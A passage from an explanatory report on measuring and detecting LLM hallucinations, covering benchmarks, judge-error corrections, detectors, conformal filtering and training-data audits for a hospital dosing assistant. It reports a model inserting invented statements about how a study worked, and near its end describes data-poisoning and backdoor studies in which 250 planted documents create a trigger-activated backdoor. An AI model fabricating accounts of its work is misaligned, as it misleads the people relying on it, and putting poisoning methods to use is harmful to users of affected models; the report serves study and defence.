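| Law | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, so the percentages are of limited use, but the effect of search is more informative. Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, mostly through large improvements in research and medicine. But with search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming.

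Search was much better at preventing invented sources than misreported ones. On the research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. But the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of its claims, compared with 73.8% without search. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. In a hospital, a misreported source is harder to spot than an invented one, because a nurse who clicks the link will find a real guideline and may not read far enough to see that it gives a different dose.

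In the three subjects with citations, the hallucination rate rose as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later, which fits the "snowballing" that Kalai and colleagues list among the causes of hallucination. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, apparently because the later questions were narrower.

Larger models hallucinated less, with average rates of 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Reasoning before answering helped most models but not all, and more reasoning did not reliably help more. On law, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer replies with more citations, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

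None of these figures is the share of statements that were false. A correct dose with a citation to the wrong guideline counts as a hallucination, and a model without web access has to recall its citations from memory, so the 60% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 probably understates its medical knowledge. HalluHard can also make a model look more reliable than it is. It measures groundedness, and its definition of hallucination deliberately excludes stale information, so a model that accurately cited a withdrawn guideline would pass.

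The averages also mix two denominators, claims for three subjects and whole replies for the fourth, which can produce very different rates. If each claim had a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a reply with five claims would have an 83% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.7⁵).

### Do tests without web search still matter?

Most people who use a model for factual work can now give it access to the web or to their own documents. With search, the leading models score close to the maximum on SimpleQA, so testing their memory without it arguably no longer matters much.

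Jackson and colleagues give two reasons for testing memory anyway. A model needs some knowledge of a subject to search it well, for example to recognise what an abbreviation stands for. Models with more knowledge also need fewer searches, which saves time and money. Jackson and colleagues add that a model with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may work well with search tools because it is more likely to look something up than to guess.

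HalluHard supports a more limited version of this argument. It shows that models still hallucinate when they can search, but largely by misreporting what a source contains, which a memory test can't detect. A score on AA-Omniscience is therefore a poor guide to the everyday accuracy of a dosing assistant that retrieves pages from the hospital's own drug list. It is more useful for predicting what the model might do when the search fails or finds nothing. A hospital could test this directly by removing some drugs from the list and asking about them.

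### Faithfulness to a supplied document

A third kind of test gives the model a document and checks whether the document supports the output. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard where models summarise documents and a trained classifier looks for unsupported statements. FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, uses longer documents and more varied requests. Its judge models first reject replies that don't properly address the request, so that a model can't do well by giving short, evasive answers.

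These tests most closely resemble the task of summarising patients' records, and the judge has all the information it needs. But they can't detect an error in the document itself, such as a wrong weight in a child's record.

Fan and colleagues also object that if a model is told to use only the document but adds a true fact from its training, the test counts this failure to follow instructions as a hallucination. The distinction matters when measuring how often models invent things, but it matters less to a hospital, which may want its assistant to stick to approved pages even when its training data included other information.

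### What the scores miss when an answer is incomplete

A reply can lead to harm even if every claim in it is true and well supported. For example, an assistant might give the correct standard dose of a drug that the kidneys remove from the body, but not mention that patients with kidney failure need less. Every claim in the reply would pass HalluHard's check, and a summary of the drug's data sheet with the same gap would count as faithful. Tests that use short questions can't detect this kind of omission, because each question asks for only one fact.

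Claim-by-claim scoring can reward leaving facts out, since a model that writes less makes fewer mistakes. Some benchmarks therefore also measure *recall*, the share of the relevant facts that the reply includes. HalluHard instead samples a fixed number of claims from each reply, which stops a model from diluting its errors with many easy claims but doesn't show what the reply left out.

To detect omissions, someone has to decide in advance what a good answer must contain. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with 5,000 conversations about health, uses criteria that doctors wrote. Artificial Analysis runs MLCR-AA, a test on long, fragmented medical records. An answer passes only if a panel of three judge models finds it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. The test has only 60 questions. On a similar test for legal work, a document that meets every criterion still gets no credit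 if it contains a material hallucination. Pass-or-fail grading suits safety-critical use better than an average over claims, because one missing warning can matter more than ten correct sentences.

### How errors by the judge change the result

A judge model can miss a hallucination or flag a sound claim. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real hallucinations that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound claims that it passes. If t is the true hallucination rate, then:

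observed rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives a correction that epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 88% of hallucinations and passes 88% of sound claims. If it flags 30% of all claims, the true hallucination rate is (0.30 − 0.12)/0.76, or about 24%. In a sample of 1,000 claims, it would have flagged about 209 hallucinations and 92 sound claims, and missed 28 hallucinations. If it flagged 12% of claims, the corrected rate would be zero, because it would flag that many even if every claim were sound.

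The value of 88% is close to a published figure. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten replies, which took about ten hours. Their judge agreed with the students' joint verdict on whether a source supported the claim in 87.9% of cases, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so even the human labels are uncertain. The judge's agreement on whether the source existed was 97.0%.

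But judges with the same agreement rate can differ in sensitivity and specificity. If half of the labelled claims were hallucinations, a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96% would agree with the students 88% of the time, and so would a judge with those two values swapped. An observed hallucination rate of 30% would mean a true rate of about 34% with the first judge and 13% with the second. The agreement figure could also easily be off by six percentage points, because the sample had only 120 claims. All of them came from research questions, so the judge may be better or worse on medical guidelines.

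Other common measures have the same limitation. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on the facts of his own life, which he could check from memory. The best judge models identified the known errors with an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. It does not count the sound claims that a judge rightly passes, so it does not give the specificity that the correction needs.

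Errors by the judge matter less for comparing models than for estimating a rate. If the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 88%, a true gap of 10 points between two models shrinks to 7.6 points in the measured rates, but the order stays the same. This holds only if the judge is equally accurate on both models. Judges may favour models from their own family, so Artificial Analysis uses panels of judges from different companies for some of its tests.

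Replacing the judge can also change scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched AA-Omniscience and two other tests to a new judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, and updated a fourth test. Most models' scores on the overall index changed by less than one point, though one rose by 2.7. Because the index combines many tests, readers can't tell from these changes how much scores on AA-Omniscience itself moved.

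A judge's mistakes distort the measured hallucination rate most when wrong answers are rare. If a dosing assistant gives 1,000 answers and 20 are wrong, a judge with 88% sensitivity and specificity would flag about 18 of the wrong answers and 118 of the correct ones. The measured hallucination rate would be about 13.5% instead of 2%. A pharmacist could get much closer to the real figure by reviewing all the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest, to estimate how many errors the judge missed.

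## Can a false answer be caught as it is produced?

A nurse can't tell from a model's hallucination rate, which is measured over many answers, whether a particular answer is false. Developers can therefore add a *detector*, a program that scores how likely each answer is to be false and flags answers that score above a threshold. The system can then warn the nurse, send the question to a pharmacist or withhold the answer.

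Suppose the dosing assistant gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and clears 90% of right ones. It raises 114 flags, 16 on wrong answers and 98 on right ones, and misses 4 wrong answers. The error rate falls from 2% across all answers to 0.45% among the 886 it clears. But only 14% of the flags are correct, so someone has to check about seven of them to find each error. If 200 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same detector would raise 240 flags, and two thirds of them would be correct. Researchers often test detectors on material where a third or a half of the answers are false, so the share of correct flags in those tests doesn't predict the share in a pharmacy.

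The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The detector in the example would get 0.85, which is better than most of the methods below. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so a detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare.

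### Agreement between repeated answers

A model that lacks a fact often gives different answers when asked the same question again. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, repeats the question several times and checks whether the new answers support or contradict the first. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any commercial model. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) cites a score of 0.93 for it, but on a different measure, AUC-PR, which rises with the share of errors in the test data.

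The best-known refinement is *semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed to catch what they call confabulations. These are false answers that are also arbitrary, so that the model may give another answer next time. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks words.
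2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

If P(c) is the probability of the group of answers with meaning c, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

The full version calculates P(c) from the probabilities that the model gave to its own words, which some commercial products do not reveal. A simpler version uses the share of the ten answers in each group, and it performed about as well. Suppose ten answers about the daily dose of a drug fall into three groups:

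| Meaning | Answers | P(c) | −P(c) × ln P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg a day | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 20 mg a day | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 100 mg a day | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. The first group might include both "5 mg twice a day" and "10 mg daily in two doses", which a method that compared only the wording would count as different answers.

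Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, against 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. The models tested are now outdated. The method can also group answers wrongly. When some answers gave the full date on which a television service launched and others gave only the year, it treated them as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. It could make the same mistake with a dosing assistant that sometimes answered "10 mg" and sometimes "10 mg with food".

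Long replies take more work to check. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question. This multiplies the computation needed for each reply, and a nurse would have to wait for the check to finish.

### When the model repeats the same mistake

Methods based on disagreement miss errors that a model makes consistently. A model that learned a withdrawn dose in training may give it in all ten answers, in which case the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a correct answer that the model had learned well. Farquhar acknowledged this in an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

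With the two-answer check in the *Nature* experiment, Gemini 3 Pro still answered 9% of questions wrongly.

These methods do worse than chance on some material. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested a detector that measures how much a model's internal activity varies over ten answers. Its AUROC was 0.27 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When a false answer was compared with a true one, the detector rated the false one as safer 73% of the time, because the model repeated popular myths with little variation.

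Studies can also miss the problem because of how they choose their questions. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2026) collected 150 answers to each of 200 questions from ten small models. False answers were more scattered than true ones, and 30 to 50 labelled answers were enough to classify the rest as true or false with an F1 score above 90%. But the study kept only questions that a model sometimes answered correctly, which excludes every question that it always gets wrong.

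Checking an answer with a different company's model helps only if the two models make different mistakes. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave leading models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of financial documents. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were answered incorrectly by four or more models. That figure fell to 14% after a review of the grading, so its size is uncertain, but the models tended to fail on the same questions under both gradings.

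The same applies to combining detectors. If two detectors had the rates in the dosing example and made independent mistakes, checking every answer that at least one of them flagged would catch 96% of wrong answers and raise false alarms on 186 right answers instead of 98. If both relied on disagreement, though, the second would miss most of the errors that the first missed, so the hospital would get the extra false alarms but catch few additional errors.

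### Probes that read internal activity

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Developers collect answers that they have labelled as true or false, run the model over them, and record these numbers, which researchers call hidden states. They then fit a formula that turns a hidden state into a probability that the text is false:

p = σ(w · h + b)

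Here h is the hidden state, w and b are values found by fitting the probe, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model computes the hidden states anyway, so a simple probe adds almost no delay. But using a probe requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital that reaches a commercial model through a programming interface can't build one, although the vendor could.

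Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. They had several open models write long, detailed answers, used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each name, date or citation as supported or not, and trained the probes on about 25,000 labelled answers.

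On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A stronger version, which also adjusts the model slightly, reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. On medical questions from HealthBench, which were not in the probes' training data, the stronger version scored 0.91 and semantic entropy 0.60. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones, so a developer would still need to pay for labelling long answers.

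Obeso and colleagues nevertheless consider their probes too unreliable for high-stakes use. At a setting that falsely flagged 10% of genuine items, the best probe caught about 70% of invented ones. False flags are more likely in a long reply because it contains many items. A correct reply with ten items would have a 65% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming the flags were independent. When the researchers used a probe to stop the model and output "I don't know", they could reduce hallucinations meaningfully only by losing about half of the correct answers.

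These probes were also built mainly to detect things that don't exist, whereas a wrong dose usually combines things that do. If a model wrongly gives a dose of amoxicillin as 50 mg, the drug and the quantity are both real, and only the combination is wrong. However, the probes did identify many wrong solutions to mathematics problems, which contain no invented names, so they may detect other kinds of error too. A detector can be useful even before anyone knows what the underlying signals mean.

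Some high scores for probes and similar methods come from badly designed tests. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detectors on six datasets and found that four of the datasets put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. Their own probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers. Two trained probes still did well on HaluBench, which does not have this flaw, averaging 0.88 across 12 open models. SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56 on the same data.

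### The model's own stated confidence

The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is in its answer. This requires no special access and no extra answers, but it works only if the stated confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Researchers usually judge stated confidence by its *expected calibration error*. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

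calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share right|

If a model assigns 90% confidence to its answers and 70% of them are right, its calibration error is 0.20. The result depends partly on how wide the confidence bins are, so many researchers also report the *Brier score*, which needs no bins. This score is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

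Good calibration does not guarantee that confidence will help find errors. Suppose one dosing assistant states 98% confidence in every answer, and 980 of its 1,000 answers are right. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence does not indicate which 20 answers are wrong. A second assistant states 100% confidence in 970 answers, all of them right, and one-in-three confidence in the other 30, of which 10 are right. Its calibration error is also zero, but a pharmacist who checked those 30 answers would find all 20 errors. The two assistants' Brier scores do differ, at 0.020 for the first and 0.007 for the second.

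Recent models differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Picking an option at random and stating 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models.

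Sánchez found a similar spread on document questions. When the folder contained only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was at least 90% for all 123 of its answers and averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more, and in its most confident group of answers, average confidence and accuracy were both about 95%. When irrelevant documents were added to the folder, stated confidence was at least 80% for 72% of the wrong answers across the six models. That share fell to about half under the revised grading, which is still far too large for a nurse to treat high confidence as a safeguard.

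A model's confidence can be much less accurate on unfamiliar problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only 10%, with a calibration error of 0.513. Choosing problems this way favours those the model overrates, so the gap between estimated and actual success might be smaller on a random set of conjectures. A hospital would create a similar bias if it let the assistant decide which questions to answer itself and which to pass to a pharmacist.

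### How the methods compare

Detector scores from separate studies are as hard to compare as hallucination rates. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) notes that benchmarks also differ in the source of their answers and in whether they label words, sentences or whole replies. To make scores comparable, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers to questions from 17 datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across four open models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

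| Method | What it uses | Question answering | Answers from supplied documents | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text of one answer | 0.62–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text of several answers | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers and their probabilities | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Perplexity | Probabilities of the words in one answer | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.54–0.64 |
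| SAPLMA, a trained probe | Hidden states | 0.74–0.81 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.57–0.67 |

The probe has the highest range in the first two columns, but some methods with access to hidden states scored below simple uses of word probabilities. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's words are according to its own probabilities, beat semantic entropy on question answering for all four models with a fraction of the computation. Semantic entropy did much worse than in the 2024 study, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues collected five answers per question instead of ten. Every method in the table did poorly on summaries, which is a bad sign for hospitals that want to summarise patients' records with a language model.

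Even large comparisons of detectors disagree. On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.78 for Li and colleagues but only 0.46 for Hussain and Kantarcioglu, which is no better than chance. The two studies used different models, and Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu relied on expert annotations. Most of the 22 detectors that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested did about as badly on RAGTruth, although their results table lists the method based on variation in internal activity at 0.78. These differences are large enough that a hospital would need to test a detector on its own questions before relying on it.

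A detector installed without testing may do worse than chance. In a smaller study, *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from four open models. The best had an AUROC of 0.69, and three of the six tended to rate false answers as safer than true ones.

All three comparisons used open models, mostly much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it is unclear how far their results apply to the models hospitals are most likely to buy. Larger models may make fewer arbitrary mistakes, in which case a larger share of their errors would be consistent ones, which are the hardest to detect.

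### Checking claims against sources

Checking each claim in an answer against a document can catch a falsehood even when the assistant repeats it consistently. Some benchmarks grade long answers this way, and similar checks can run while the assistant is in use. They need a good source but no access to the original model. A check against the hospital's current drug list would flag the withdrawn dose even if the assistant gave it ten times out of ten. If the list is out of date, the check may flag the correct dose as wrong.

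The check can be slow because, as Obeso and colleagues note, one sentence may contain tens of claims, each needing several searches. It also makes mistakes. When they inserted 904 known errors into Wikipedia passages, their labelling system, which uses web search, caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. At the same rates, a checker run on the dosing assistant's 1,000 answers would catch 16 of the 20 wrong ones and raise about 155 false alarms.

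Comparing a claim with a passage that someone has already found takes less computation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that small models trained to judge whether one text implies another matched or outperformed language models that rated each claim, with less than a hundredth of the computation. A hospital could therefore run such a check on every answer. But the researchers supplied a suitable reference text each time, and finding the right page is often harder than comparing a claim with it. In Sánchez's test, adding irrelevant documents to the folder reduced the six models' accuracy by 4 to 18 percentage points. A checker that searches a hospital's files would have the same problem.

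A check for false answers has to cover every claim, not just those that are easy to verify. While preparing the study with help from Claude Fable 5, Sánchez noticed that the model had combined accurate tables of results with three invented statements about how the study worked. This is a single case, but a dosing assistant might similarly give the right dose with an invented reason for it, which a check of the numbers alone would miss.

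### Filtering claims to meet an error target

None of these detectors comes with a promise about the errors that remain. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical technique, can turn any of their scores into one. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used it to remove doubtful claims from an answer until the rest met a chosen target. The method works as follows:

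1. Collect n test questions, have the model answer them, and split each answer into claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, and have people label it true or false.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim.
4. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest. If α is the acceptable error rate, choose the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
5. In use, remove every claim that does not score above the chosen threshold.

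With 99 test questions and an acceptable error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9, so the filter uses the 90th threshold. A new question also has some lowest safe threshold, which nobody knows in advance. If the new question comes from the same source as the test questions, that threshold is equally likely to fall at any of 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th, in which case the filter removes every false claim. This gives the guarantee:

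P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The argument holds for any model and any confidence score, but with a bad score the filter has to remove more true claims. In the original experiments with GPT-4, now an old model, filtering raised the share of fully correct biographies from 30% to 80% and the share of fully correct answers to mathematics problems from 75% to 95%. The filter kept most of the claims in both cases.

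A stricter target needs more labelled test answers. With n labelled answers, the acceptable error rate can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999. The guarantee is an average over all questions. If 10% of questions are about insulin, the filter could meet a 90% target with only 60% of the insulin answers fully correct, as long as just over 93% of the others were.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct. Chen and colleagues found that high targets often left little or nothing of the answer. Removing only some claims may be more dangerous, because the filter could keep the standard dose but remove a true warning about kidney failure that scored too low.

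The guarantee depends on new questions resembling the test questions. Strictly, the two sets must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as if someone had shuffled them together. Hospitals rarely meet this condition for long. A children's ward may start using an assistant that was tested on questions about adults, the hospital may adopt a new drug, or nurses may change how they ask questions once they learn what the assistant handles well. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee failed when the type of question changed or when they added misleading material. Moon's separate filter, tuned on one set of trivia questions, failed on another.

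The condition can fail even if the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight models under 12 combinations of settings, such as the amount of randomness in the output and the numerical precision of the weights. When only these settings changed after the threshold was chosen, the guarantee could cover a share of cases well below what tests under matching settings had suggested, and the effect varied between models. A vendor might lower the precision to save money. The hospital would then need to label a new set of answers and choose a new threshold, which it can do only if the vendor tells it about the change.

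## How can training data and source documents be checked?

Checking an answer against a document helps only if the document is right. A model's training data is much harder to check than the documents it searches, because there is so much more of it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Someone reading one document a minute without a break would need about 6,000 years. A hospital might have 2,000 guidelines and drug sheets for its dosing assistant to search. Pharmacists who spent 15 minutes on each could check them all in 500 hours of work.

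### Five properties to check

Consistency is worth checking in addition to the four parts of veracity (truth, currency, completeness and known origin), because a contradiction between two documents can expose an error that nobody would notice in either one alone.

| Property | A question about a dosing table | Can developers measure it on trillions of words? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Was the dose right when someone wrote it down? | Only by estimating it from a sample |
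| Currency | Has the regulator changed the dose since? | Partly. Many pages have a date, but few name the page that replaced them |
| Completeness | Does the table cover kidney failure, and every group of patients? | Only for topics on a list, by counting mentions |
| Consistency | Do other pages give a different dose? | Software can find copies, but can look for contradictions only in samples |
| Known origin | Who published the table? | Mostly. The software that collects pages can record their addresses |

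Checking every pair of documents in a set of 3.2 billion for contradictions would take about 5 billion billion comparisons, so developers have to limit the search to narrow subjects.

Documents can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Models trained on contradictory answers tend to favour the correct one, but *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) found no such preference in its main experiments when the false answers followed one coherent rule and were as common as the true ones. Scattered typing errors in dosing tables may therefore do less damage than one withdrawn table that many websites copied.

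### Sampling audits

The simplest way to estimate accuracy is to check a random sample. If a share p of n sampled documents contains errors, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The formula does not include the collection's size, so a sample of 10,000 documents is as informative about a collection of a trillion words as about one of a billion.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes an audit of two collections of training text written by a language model. A judge model assessed 10,000 documents from each collection and found factual errors in 15.09% of those from one and 8.65% of those from the other. About a third of the documents contained nothing the judge could classify as true or false. Excluding those documents, the error rates were about 23% and 13%.

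The judge flagged 15.09% of the sampled documents as containing errors. The margin of error is only 0.7 percentage points, but the judge's own mistakes could matter much more. If it correctly classified 88% of the documents with errors and 88% of those without, only about 4% of documents would actually contain errors. People could check the judge's decisions on part of the sample, which is slow but only has to be done once per collection.

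### Filters, duplicates and source weights

Developers can't correct billions of documents, so they mostly choose which ones to keep. Many use a *quality classifier*, a small program that scores every document. They train it on examples of good text, or on a language model's ratings of how educational some documents are, and then keep the documents that score above a threshold.

None of these steps checks whether a page is true. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes DCLM, a widely used classifier whose examples of good text came partly from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that a classifier that rates how educational text is gave higher scores to text reworded in the style of Wikipedia. A page that gives a withdrawn dose in encyclopaedic prose could therefore score higher than a pharmacist's terse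 notice that gives the current one.

Quality classifiers improve models' test results. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes this to the removal of bad text, and disputes that the classifiers' scores measure quality in any deeper sense. The benefit depends on how much bad text is left to remove. Meng and colleagues applied DCLM and another standard filter to a collection that Nvidia had already cleaned. At all five model sizes, models trained on the filtered text were worse at predicting unseen text than models trained on a random selection. This may be partly because the unseen text came from the same collection. On a separate set of 22 tasks, the differences were small, but random selection did better in eight of ten comparisons.

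Meng and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash count the false claims and faulty reasoning steps in some of the documents, at a cost they call non-trivial. Using these counts to help choose text worked only slightly better than using easily computed measures such as length and variety of wording. But the researchers scored the results by how well a model predicted text, which doesn't show whether its answers became more accurate.

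Removing duplicates changes how much influence a statement has. Software computes a short code, called a *hash*, from each document and deletes all but one of the documents with matching codes. Other methods find near-copies by comparing overlapping runs of words. Removing duplicates stops a widely copied error from counting thousands of times, but it also removes repetitions of correct facts. Miao and Kearns found that repeating a small share of training examples reduced hallucination. Removing duplicates also can't show which of two different dosing tables is current.

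Developers can also give more weight to publishers they trust. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) suggests doing this for sensitive topics, and giving less weight to medical pages that rely heavily on low-impact journals. This should help on average, but even a trusted publisher, such as a regulator, may still have a withdrawn table on its website.

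China Mobile added the date, author and source of documents to the training text so that a model could learn to connect a statement with its time and origin. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2025) report in *JT-Safe* that the resulting model did 1.79% better on average than a similar-sized Qwen model on tests of safety and trustworthiness. The two models also differed in other ways, including their post-training, so the added details may not explain the gain. Feng and colleagues concede that cleaning cannot remove every factual error from such a large dataset.

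### Provenance records and tracing

*Provenance* is the record of where data came from and what has happened to them since. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a guide from an American research organisation, recommends checking documents with methods including hashes and digital signatures. A file's hash changes if anyone alters a single character, and a signature shows who issued the file. These checks can confirm that a dosing table is the one the regulator published, but not that it is still in force, because a withdrawn table keeps its valid signature.

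*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 95 publications, explains that a model's weights do not link back to the training data. Researchers therefore try to reconstruct the connection after training.

OLMoTrace does this by looking for matching text:

1. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the longest and most unusual of these, up to about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
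3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how well they match the topic of the conversation.

The search is fast because the Allen Institute sorts the data in advance. Its index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. A search can find the right place among 4.6 trillion entries in about 42 steps by repeatedly halving the list. Tracing an answer took 4.5 seconds on average.

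Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. For example, "10 mg once a day" could match a page about a different drug. Exact matching also misses reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with changed names. OLMoTrace did poorly on passages longer than 15 tokens because every new name interrupted the match.

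*Influence functions* address causation more directly. They estimate how the model's output would change if one training document had counted slightly more:

change in loss on the answer ≈ −g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

The *loss* is the prediction error that training reduces. Each g lists how much the loss on that text changes as each weight changes, and H describes how these rates of change across the training data vary with the weights. A negative result means the document made the answer more likely. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 32 billion weights it would have about 10²¹ entries. Researchers can approximate H, but they would also need g for every document, and Liu and colleagues consider the method intractable for training data of trillions of tokens. Even an exact result would show only which documents shaped the answer, and someone would still have to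 check whether those documents were true.

### How little false text can matter

False text can enter training data by accident, as when websites copy a withdrawn dose recommendation, or because someone planted it, which researchers call *data poisoning*. In January 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Alber and colleagues in which false medical text made up as little as 0.001% of the training data. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system behind the study, this significantly raised the risk of medical harm, yet popular benchmarks did not detect the affected models. A buyer who relied on benchmark scores would therefore have missed the problem. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8%, which is modest.

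In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a larger experiment on *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours that a particular phrase activates. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted documents in the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

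A sampling audit would almost certainly miss 250 documents hidden among 3.2 billion. A random sample of 10,000 would have less than a 0.1% chance of including even one.

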